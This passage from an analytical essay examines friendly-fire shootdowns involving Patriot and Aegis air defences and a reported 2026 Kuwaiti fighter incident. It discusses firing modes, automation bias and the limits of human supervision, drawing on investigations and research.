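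People familiar with the episode were already saying on 3 March that ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti Hornet had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. A video that emerged later that week appeared to show a Hornet close to a burning F-15E. TWZ thought the video was probably genuine but could not confirm it (*Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, 2026).

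In June, *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* (Naylor, 2026) attributed the shootdown to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 without qualification.

The investigation's findings do not appear to be public. In late September, the Brazilian aviation report *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) said that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three aircraft as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no cause.

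If the reports that a fighter was responsible are right, the incident is poor evidence against Patriot or AI. It would show that a pilot at close range can also fail to recognize a friend. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first query the other aircraft's IFF and then, if there is no friendly answer, go and look at it. Even a silent transponder, he said, is no reason to fire unless the aircraft shows hostile intent. This standard is stricter than the Patriot crew's in 2003, when silence and a matching flight path were enough.

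A former Hornet pilot told TWZ that he could imagine one accidental shot, but not three. He wondered whether a controller on the ground had directed the Kuwaiti pilot towards the F-15s, so that the pilot had "seen what he wanted to see". That is speculation, but it would make the three shots easier to explain, because a pilot who had already accepted that the whole formation was hostile would need to make only one mistake. Pilots have also misidentified aircraft by sight before. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, took them for hostile and shot both down, killing 26 people.

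## Firing modes and the people who supervise them: Patriot and the Navy Hornet

If the reports from Kuwait are right, the pilot who shot down three F-15s in 2026 chose to fire. Accounts differ on whether the Patriot launch that destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq on 2 April 2003 was intended, and they suggest different remedies. By one account, an officer gave an order that he understood as "get ready", and the system fired because its batteries were in automatic mode. By another, the crews mistook the jet for a missile and meant to shoot it down.

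### What each mode leaves to the operator

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how much a computer does by itself on a ten-step scale adapted from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step 1 the computer offers no help, and at step 10 it acts and ignores the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds to step 5, where the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the operator approves. Automatic mode corresponds to step 6, where the computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time.

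The two modes are adjacent on the scale, but they differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. An operator who is distracted or unsure may let a missile through in semi-automatic mode, or let the system destroy a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

Hawley thinks the gap between the modes was much wider than one step. Semi-automatic Patriot was a modest advance on Hawk, the Army's previous system, while automatic mode brought in Safeguard's logic. His main complaint is that automatic mode was "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence how the system chose its targets. For example, a setting might require a target to be above a minimum speed before the system fired, or suspend automatic fire along friendly aircraft's return routes. Without such settings, an operator who distrusted one part of the logic had to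 accept all of it or switch it off.

The Army knew early that Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. Hawley's team found this before the system entered service, and the first guidance to crews told them not to use the mode. It stayed in the system because the Safeguard logic was available and a Cold War attack might one day require automatic operation.

In 1991 Iraqi Scuds came too fast for semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot's reputation soared, and in Hawley's telling the Army became complacent. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that operators had very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. That was true, but in 2003 more than a thousand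 friendly aircraft a day were also flying in the same airspace.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After a Patriot shot down the British Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before the next launch. They didn't want to give up automatic mode, so some units put their launchers on standby. The system could still track and select targets but could not fire.

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
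|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

Lieutenant Nathan White was one of two Hornet pilots flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk that night. UPI (2003) reported that avoiding Patriot missiles had been among his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

In Hawley's account, a Patriot radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and investigators later blamed electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or forgot, so his order moved them from the bottom left of the table to the bottom right. The first available launcher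 fired.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by colliding with it. It flies towards the place where the computer expects the target to be, then switches on its own radar seeker to find it. There was no ballistic missile, but the seeker picked up White's Hornet nearby and the interceptor steered into it, killing White.

The standby rule was sensible, but it helped cause the accident. It made keeping launchers on standby the last barrier against firing without changing the old wording, and "ready" sounds like a preparation. The director seems to have thought he would get a second look after giving the order, when in fact the order removed that chance.

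The Army later replaced the standby rule with a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, the launchers can stay ready, but an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. This is close to semi-automatic mode, and it means that readying the launchers can no longer cause a missile to fire, as it could in 2003.

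### Did anyone mean to fire?

US Central Command, which ran the war, published a summary of its investigation in December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported its contents. A Patriot battery mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, detected the aircraft, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

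Central Command described an aircraft that people misidentified and then deliberately attacked, while Hawley describes a phantom target and an accidental launch. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Dallas television station by a reporter who had travelled with the battalion, agrees with each account in part. It relied partly on unnamed Army sources. They said the order to bring up the launchers "cocked the gun" and set off an automatic launch, as Hawley says. They also said that several batteries were tracking the supposed missile, as Central Command says, and that the screens showed it launching from Iraq and landing on the forward battery's own position.

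The disagreement about the order may be mostly about wording. Hawley himself calls it "tantamount to an order to engage", and a short official summary could easily have reported it as one. It is harder to settle what the track was. Hawley's earlier writing, including the 2011 article, treats the Hornet itself as the misclassified object, as Central Command does. The interference might also have corrupted the track of a real aircraft, in which case both descriptions would be partly true. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so nobody could accurately reconstruct what the screens had shown.

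Another dispute concerns blame. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the summary gave no details. Hawley insists that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because the director could have aborted the missile in flight, reasoning that Hawley calls hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

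The growing confidence in Central Command's version is easy to understand, and it was probably a mistake. When a report comes in, a careful operator should update the odds like this:

odds after the report = odds before × R

R is how many times likelier the report is if there is a missile than if there isn't. As an invented example, suppose the odds of a real missile are 1 to 1,000 beforehand and R is 100. One battery's report raises the odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. A second report, from a battery whose errors are unrelated to the first's, raises them to 10 to 1, or about 91 percent. But if the same interference or software flaw would have fooled both batteries, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at about 9 percent. The real batteries used the same type of radar and the same software, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

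The track's speed could have exposed the mistake. Riggs explains that an operator could press a tab to see it and so tell a jet from a missile. At the forward battery, the missiles had launched before anyone could check. About 100 miles to the south, another crew saw its screen reclassify the second Hornet from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. That crew was further back and had more time. It received an order to launch, but its officers checked the flight data first and held their fire.

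This part of the story rests on unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, it bears on both accounts. If the director fully intended to fire, an extra approval button would have saved nobody, because he and both batteries believed the target was a missile. If he fired by accident, the button would have added a few seconds. In either case, the speed reading could have saved White, but only if someone had the time and the habit to look at it.

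### A fighter attacks a battery, and the Air Force takes away authority

Between the two shootdowns, in late March, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery, killing no one. The Defense Science Board counts this as the war's third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot and says the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

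If that sequence is right, one false identification set off another. A pilot has very little time to respond when he learns that a missile radar is tracking him, and this one had no quick way to find out whose radar it was. Like the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, he had full authority to engage and attacked friendly forces in self-defence, relying on an instrument's warning.

After a Patriot battery shot down the Hornet, the Air Force stopped letting Patriot crews decide when to fire and required them to get its permission first. Until then, according to Riggs, the batteries had been "weapons free", so a battalion could launch without asking anyone above it. The new rule would have prevented the Hornet launch, provided that the controllers knew where their own aircraft were.

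It would also have blocked most shots at real missiles. In the earlier example of a Scud detected at 100 kilometres, the crew had about 25 seconds to decide, so if the Air Force took half a minute to answer a request, the answer would come too late to fire. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

The day after White's death, Riggs's sources said, the forward battery's screen displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to fire in that situation, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. Unlike the ban, this restraint left the crew able to fire at a missile they believed was real, but they learned it only after a death. Mistrust can also make soldiers doubt a real missile. After a neighbouring battery shot down the first Iraqi missile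 of the war, one of its soldiers admitted that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real.

### Why supervisors miss the machine's mistakes

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked for help with what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had known about this problem for decades. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

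Patriot crews had few friendly shootdowns to watch for. About 60 units served in Iraq for 30 days, or roughly 1,800 unit-days, and they shot down two friendly aircraft. At that rate, a single unit would shoot one down about once every 900 days of combat, or two and a half years. False tracks were much more common, at least where White was flying, but most vanished without consequence, so seeing them did little to prepare crews for a dangerous one.

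Bainbridge also noticed that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are usually the hardest. A designer at Sikorsky, the helicopter company, admitted in Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* that when his profession doesn't know how to do something, "we just hand the control back to the human being". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, call the result a Catch-22, because the Army installs a machine that should outperform an operator, then expects the operator to notice when the machine is wrong.

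To do that, the operator needs what psychologists call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. In Hawley's account, the tactical director perceived a track and understood it as a threat, but he did not foresee the launch because he had lost track of which mode his own equipment was in. An operator who had been working each engagement by hand could hardly have made that mistake, but someone who only supervises has to keep track of what the machine is doing as well as what is in the sky.

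Supervising a machine also erodes skill, because people lose abilities they rarely use. Kahn and her colleagues cite Air France 447, an airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and never recovered. Airbus's automatic protections normally prevent stalls, so pilots get little practice in recognizing one. The same protections have helped make flying much safer overall.

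Patriot training might have made up for some of this, but it mostly taught routines. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, reports that the Army's board of inquiry criticized "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but that knowledge did not reach the training or the procedures. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody had tested whether they could. When false tracks appeared in Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs heard the manufacturer's trainer say that he could not reproduce them for practice. A battery in Jordan had seen similar tracks, but nobody told the units in Kuwait.

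Operators in this position tend towards automation bias, accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn and her colleagues distinguish errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. The Patriot shootdowns were mostly errors of commission. Lack of time only partly explains these errors. In the same paper, they describe how the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches because it trusted a faulty accounting system, even though it had years to check.

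Two experiments published in 2024 measured the effect more directly:

- Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security setting, with advice from either a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the excess levelled off among those who knew most.
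- Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked several hundred people to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone attack, then let them reconsider after hearing a robot's opinion. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, most people changed their answers, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50.

The participants in these studies were students or members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. A Patriot officer might be more careful, or might trust the machine more because he was trained to. Still, advice with no information in it caused a large drop, 20 percentage points, among people who had already formed their own view. The Patriot crews often had only the machine's assessment to begin with.

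Hawley had predicted most of this. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against automatic mode and argued the case with the people who developed the system and its training, but got "nowhere". After the shootdowns he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's specialists told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. The version that he and his colleagues published in 2005 discusses the 2003 war, so it does not show exactly what he wrote in 1992. Hawley himself makes a more modest claim, that his field can foresee the kinds of error a system will produce but not how many there will be or when.

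### Army and Navy crews

Kahn and her colleagues compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how much depends on the organization, since the two systems give crews much the same automation options. The Army made automatic engagement the default, drilled its crews in routines and had two people in a van run the battery's part of the battle. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors, including officers, work on identifying each track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic setting. In its training material, the Navy tells them that the equipment may fail and that they are responsible.

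The researchers conclude that the Army leaned towards relying on the machine and the Navy towards relying on the human operator. Their evidence supports that, but it doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer. Aegis crews have also shot down the wrong aircraft, as the Vincennes did in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024. Each system has had only a handful of accidents, which is too few for a comparison. The systems also face different tasks. Patriot has often had to stop ballistic missiles within seconds, and human judgment is easier to rely on when there is more time.

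The Navy's scepticism also has a limit. The 1991 manual that Kahn and her colleagues quote warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty and advises getting as many aircraft as possible to the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The same inference from silence led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. Under enough time pressure, the two services' instructions are much alike.

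### How far training and design can help

Defenders of supervised automation can reply that Patriot's crews failed because the Army prepared them badly, and that better training, a more questioning culture and better displays would fix this. The crew that held its fire on the second Hornet supports their view, as do nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, which Hawley names as places where people run dangerous systems for years with few accidents.

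The Army tried some of these remedies, with mixed results. In 2006 it tested new Patriot software together with a battalion command post modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, so that more people would share the decision. In the evaluation, which Hawley took part in, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had also arrived poorly trained, having completed every training event but missed many of the goals. The test therefore shows little about what good training could achieve, but it is strong evidence that an army can buy new equipment after a disaster and still not supply the training.

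Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school later tried to improve training with a demonstration course built around "deliberate practice", repeated work on hard cases under expert instructors. They ran it with soldiers from a Patriot unit. The results were positive, according to an Armed Forces Journal article, but that judgement comes from the people who designed the course, and the article gives no figures. Units could then acquire the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Around the same time, the Pentagon's head of testing concluded that Patriot needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

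Much of the difficulty comes from how the Army manages people. Operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, and the personnel system usually moves them on before then. In Kahn and Horowitz's experiment, the people who over-trusted the AI were those with a little knowledge, so a short course could leave a crew prone to the same error.

Better displays and controls, such as Weapon Safe, might work faster, since they don't depend on how long soldiers stay. The Sikorsky designer quoted above described another approach for helicopters, in which the computer returns a task to the pilot only when it determines that he is ready. That suits a cruise at altitude, but it is less useful against a ballistic missile, which may arrive before the operator is ready.

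How much all this can achieve depends on time, and a simple model shows why. A supervisor stops a wrong shot only if he notices a problem, understands it and acts soon enough:

chance of stopping a wrong shot = chance of noticing × chance of understanding × chance of acting in time

If each chance is 80 percent, he stops about half of the wrong shots (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Perfect training and displays might raise the first two to 100 percent, and he would then stop 80 percent of them. But if the attack is so fast that he has only a 10 percent chance of acting in time, he stops at most 10 percent, even with perfect training and displays.

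Estimates of that time vary widely even for the same event. The RAF inquiry estimated that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, while Hawley's 2007 study put it at less than ten seconds. If the crew had a minute, the reply about training is convincing and the larger command post crew makes sense. In ten seconds, extra people would mostly add delay, and the useful human decisions are made before the track appears, when people choose the mode and what the system may fire at.

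## A person decides with correct data on the screen: Aegis and Iran Air 655

Patriot crews in 2003 had two firing modes, while public descriptions of Aegis list four. A ship's captain can set the conditions that determine which objects each mode applies to. In manual mode, sailors carry out every step of an engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares a shot against any track that meets the captain's conditions, and a person decides whether to take it. Auto SM (for Standard Missile, the ship's main weapon against aircraft) automates more of the steps, but no missile leaves until somebody acts. In Auto-Special, the ship fires by itself at every track that meets the conditions unless someone stops it. A person is in the loop in the first three modes and on the loop in Auto-Special.

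The Navy calls the conditions *doctrine statements*. Each is an if-then rule that the crew enters beforehand. If a track has a certain speed, height, distance or identity, the computer takes a certain action, which may be only to sound an alert. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists the statements in force on the Aegis cruiser Vincennes on 3 July 1988. One labelled an unidentified track "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, which is about twice the speed of sound or more. Another made the ship send an IFF query to every track beyond 5 miles once a minute. The Pentagon blacked out one entry, which may have dealt with firing.

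Doctrine statements let a captain set the numerical criteria for firing before an attack. Like Patriot's missile criteria, they can be too broad or too narrow. The captain of the Vincennes turned a firing key himself to shoot down Iran Air 655, without using a doctrine statement.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Iran and Iraq were at war in 1988, and American warships were escorting oil tankers through the Persian Gulf. On the morning of 3 July, Captain Will Rogers took the Vincennes north to look into a report of Iranian gunboats near merchant ships. At 06:15 GMT his helicopter reported that one group of boats had fired on it. Rogers asked for permission to attack and received it, and at 06:43 the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire.

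Four minutes later, Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military. The Airbus was 27 minutes late. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, reconstructed the flight from the ship's computer tapes, radio recordings and testimony.

| Time (GMT) | Distance and height on the ship's tapes | In the ship's control room |
|---|---|---|
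| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The first radio warning goes out |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports an IFF code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers has permission to fire but waits |
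| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, a sailor begins to report a descent |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile launches |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

All 290 people aboard died.

The first label came from a standing order for crews to treat every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The order worked much like a doctrine statement, except that people carried it out. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, had it corrected after the shootdown.

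The F-14 label came from a misplaced range gate. Aegis queried the airliner automatically and received the same reply throughout the flight, code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The sailor in charge of identification also had a separate IFF display, which accepted replies only from a chosen patch of airspace called the range gate. He had to move the gate by hand to follow a moving target. He selected the airliner as it took off, then left the gate over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A reply then appeared in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at the airfield. A ship that far away could not normally receive a signal from an aircraft on the ground, but that day the air was bending radio waves along the surface of the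 sea.

Rogers, meanwhile, was mostly occupied with the boats. At 06:50 a shell jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and equipment fell from the desks in the control room. The internal voice circuit used for reports to the captain degraded because so many people had joined it, and the crew had to switch to another. When an officer stood up and called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

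The range and altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer who relayed track information began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. The officer Rogers relied on for air defence passed the reports on. Fogarty put the time between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire at 20 to 30 seconds.

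### Why the crew reported a descent

The ship's tapes show the airliner climbing from take-off until the missile hit, and sailors on the frigate Sides, 18 miles away, also saw it climb. The petty officer's console would have shown its altitude rising.

Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a story unconsciously alters new information to fit it. The petty officer was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and a fighter about to attack might well dive. Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have confused range with altitude on his display, or read out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, because the range was falling as the plane approached.

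Poor displays explain why nobody corrected him. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude as it changed. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude on a small console, remember it and read it again seconds later. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried a mock-up of the system and recommended that the large screens show "ascending" or "descending" beside a track.

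A better screen would not have helped the air-defence officer, who had the correct altitude on his console and never checked it. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", he testified, meaning people he had worked with and found reliable. Three other sailors supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that belief independently. If they had all heard it from the same person on the same circuit, their agreement added no more evidence than the second Patriot battery's did in 2003.

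Rogers had a different explanation, which Dotterway (1992) supports in her Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. She compares the ship's data with the crew's recollections and draws on interviews with Rogers. She concludes that the crew failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than the Navy had thought.

The track numbers could have caused the confusion. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, and the Sides numbered it 4131. At 06:48 the linked computers identified the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131. Three minutes later the British destroyer Manchester transmitted the number 4474 for a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. After that, anyone on the Vincennes who typed in 4474 would have seen the wrong aircraft. The tapes show that one operator called up that number for five seconds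 at 06:52, when the military aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Several of the crew later remembered the target as flying at 445 or 450 knots, but the airliner was flying at about 380.

The match in speed is suggestive, but the altitude fits less well. Crew members remembered 7,800 feet, while the other aircraft was above 11,000 when the operator looked. The system also dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds later, which on Fogarty's timing was before the reports of a descent reached Rogers. Fogarty traced the 7,800 feet to the airliner itself, which fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit. If he was right, some of the crew remembered a correct reading from after the hit as one from before the launch.

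### The rules and the captain

Some critics trace the cause further back, to the orders and the man who carried them out. After the Iraqi attack on the Stark in 1987, the Navy gave its captains revised rules of engagement. By Crowe's summary, captains did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. The rules required a crew to identify an aircraft positively before attacking it, unless it had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. The exception for hostile intent mattered most, because a captain has to infer intent from an aircraft's behaviour.

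"Loosened" fairly describes the effect but may be too strong for the text of the rules, since an older order, apparently from 1986, already told captains that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". The biggest change was probably the lesson captains drew from the Stark, which Fogarty lists among the reasons for Rogers's decision.

Under the same orders, captains had to do more than call on the radio if an aircraft kept coming. They could aim a fire-control radar at it, shoot flares, flash lights or fire warning shots. The Vincennes repeated its radio warnings and aimed its fire-control radar at the plane, but airliners normally carry no equipment to detect such radar. The timeline records no flares or warning shots.

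David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, blamed Rogers more directly. In the Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings* in 1989, he called the shootdown the climax of an aggressiveness he had seen in Rogers over the previous month. In 1992 the Newsweek investigation *Sea of Lies* accused the Navy of concealing that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters, where Rogers had followed the boats. Fogarty's own findings include the entry into Iranian waters, though the rules allowed a ship to pursue attackers there while they remained a threat.

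Carlson had watched the same aircraft on 3 July and judged that it was no danger. He told investigators that it would not pass close to his ship, that F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships, and that it was giving off no radar signals. Some of his crew had worked out that it was an airliner. His judgement is good evidence that a captain could have read the situation correctly, but his task was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards him and he was not in a gun battle.

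Aggressiveness explains why the Vincennes was in that battle, about a mile from the centre line of a civilian airway, better than it explains the last two minutes. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off for more than a minute because the supposed fighter was not using its radar.

### Did the errors matter?

Crowe approved the investigation in a covering memorandum that went further than Fogarty had in defending Rogers. He accepted that the reports of an F-14 and of a descent were false, but denied that they were critical. Without the F-14 report, he argued, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He added that an attacker could hide its military code and could fire from 13,000 feet without diving first.

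Crist disagreed about the descent and wrote that the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

One way to test Crowe's claim is to remove the two false reports and ask what evidence remained. Most of it was nearly as likely to come from an airliner as from a fighter:

- The aircraft flew straight at the ship, but the ship had moved almost under the airway.
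- It didn't answer the warnings. The Navy's briefing for arriving ships said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress frequency. Fogarty thought that the airline pilot, who was busy with his climb and with air traffic control, was probably not listening to the civilian one either.
- Its speed, about 380 knots, was normal for an F-14 on patrol (350 to 400) and only slightly high for a climbing Airbus (350 to 370).
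- The ship detected no radar signals from it. An F-14 can fly with its radar off, and an Airbus climbing at that angle would have been hard to detect.

That evidence settled little, so the decision depended on the IFF code, the altitude and how likely an attack was in the first place. Suppose Rogers had thought an attack and an innocent flight equally likely, and that an attacker was ten times more likely than an airliner to show the F-14 code and five times more likely to be descending. By the rule from the Patriot case (odds after a report = odds before × R), the two reports would raise the odds of an attack to 50 to 1, a probability of 98 percent. With the true readings, if the missing military code halves the odds and the steady climb divides them by five, the odds would instead fall to 1 to 10, or about 9 percent.

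The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what Crowe's view implied. If the errors made no difference, a prudent captain would have fired at an aircraft that was probably innocent, because he could not rule out an attack. Crowe came close to saying this when he wrote that Rogers could suspect the contact "until proved otherwise".

Even odds may also be too high. F-14s had flown from Bandar Abbas on each of the previous eight days without attacking a ship, and Fogarty found no record of an F-14 ever bombing one. But American commanders had warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian aircraft had joined a naval battle in the same waters in April. The airliner was scheduled to leave at 06:20, and the F-14 patrol had begun at 07:00 on the two previous mornings, so an aircraft taking off at 06:47 could have been either.

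Rogers held fire at 20 miles, which is the best evidence against Crowe's view because it shows that the F-14 label and the unanswered warnings had not been enough to make him fire. He fired after hearing that the aircraft was descending, but those reports arrived just as he was running out of time. He wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, because his missiles would be less effective at shorter range, and it was already within the 13-mile range of the Maverick missiles he feared it might carry. Either the reports or the lack of time could explain why he fired when he did. Rogers testified that the altitude was only one piece of information among many.

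The records are not enough to tell these two causes apart. Fogarty's list of recorded circuits does not include the internal one that carried the descent reports, so the evidence for when those reports were made depends on the memories of people who were wrong about the altitude. Investigators also could not recover the data showing what Rogers and his two senior advisers had called up on their consoles.

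If Crowe was right, correct data alone would not have saved the airliner, and the useful changes would have been to the default label, the standard for hostile intent and the means of recognizing airliners. One simple way to recognize airliners would have been to listen to air traffic control. At about the time Rogers turned the key, the airline pilot was making a routine position report to controllers at Bandar Abbas. The Vincennes could not hear it because each American ship in the Gulf had one civilian-band radio, tuned to the distress frequency, and changing its preset channels could take more than an hour.

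### Would Aegis have fired by itself?

Aegis had better information than Rogers did. In Auto-Special mode, whether Aegis fired would have depended on the doctrine statement. The first rule below is the one the Vincennes used to label a track as an enemy, applied here as if it had also authorized firing. The other three are hypothetical.

| Rule for firing automatically | Would Iran Air 655 have met it? |
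|---|---|
| Faster than 1,150 knots and above 55,000 feet | No. It never exceeded 400 knots or 14,000 feet |
| Below 1,000 feet and faster than 500 knots, like a sea-skimming missile | No |
| Closing on the ship and descending | No. The tapes show a steady climb |
| Closing, labelled "assumed enemy" and within 20 miles | Yes, more than a minute before Rogers fired |

The first three rules use only the radar's measurements, which were correct. The last uses a label that a person had entered under the standing order. With that rule, Aegis would have fired sooner and killed the same 290 people, without a pause at 20 miles to consider why the supposed fighter's radar was off.

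A captain expecting an attack by aircraft would have had good reason to choose something like the last rule, because a fighter with an anti-ship missile can fly as high and as slowly as an airliner. The first three rules would have spared the Airbus, but also a real F-14. So the shootdown does not show that automatic fire would have been safer, but it does show that a rule limited to fast or very low objects, which a crew has the least time to handle, would have left this decision to people. On 3 July the ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic with "hold fire" switched on, so it could not shoot unless somebody released it.

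Automating some of the steps before firing might have given Rogers more time. The first missile left 17 seconds after he turned the key. An inexperienced officer had repeatedly pressed "engage" without first selecting a weapon, and another operator had asked more than 20 times for permission to assign a guidance radar. If the computer had prepared the shot, Rogers could have waited perhaps ten seconds longer. That might have been enough time for someone to read the altitude twice, if anyone had thought to do so.

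### The Gettysburg, December 2024

Another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down a Super Hornet 36 years later. It was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called the event puzzling, because the Gettysburg had far better sensors than the Vincennes and a network that combined its data with data from other ships and aircraft.

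Much of that equipment was not working properly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship's IFF had been failing intermittently in several ways. Link 16, the radio network on which American ships and aircraft share positions, was also unreliable. Seck reported that it had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The ship had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems too. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, so they had no reason to discount the missing friendly replies.

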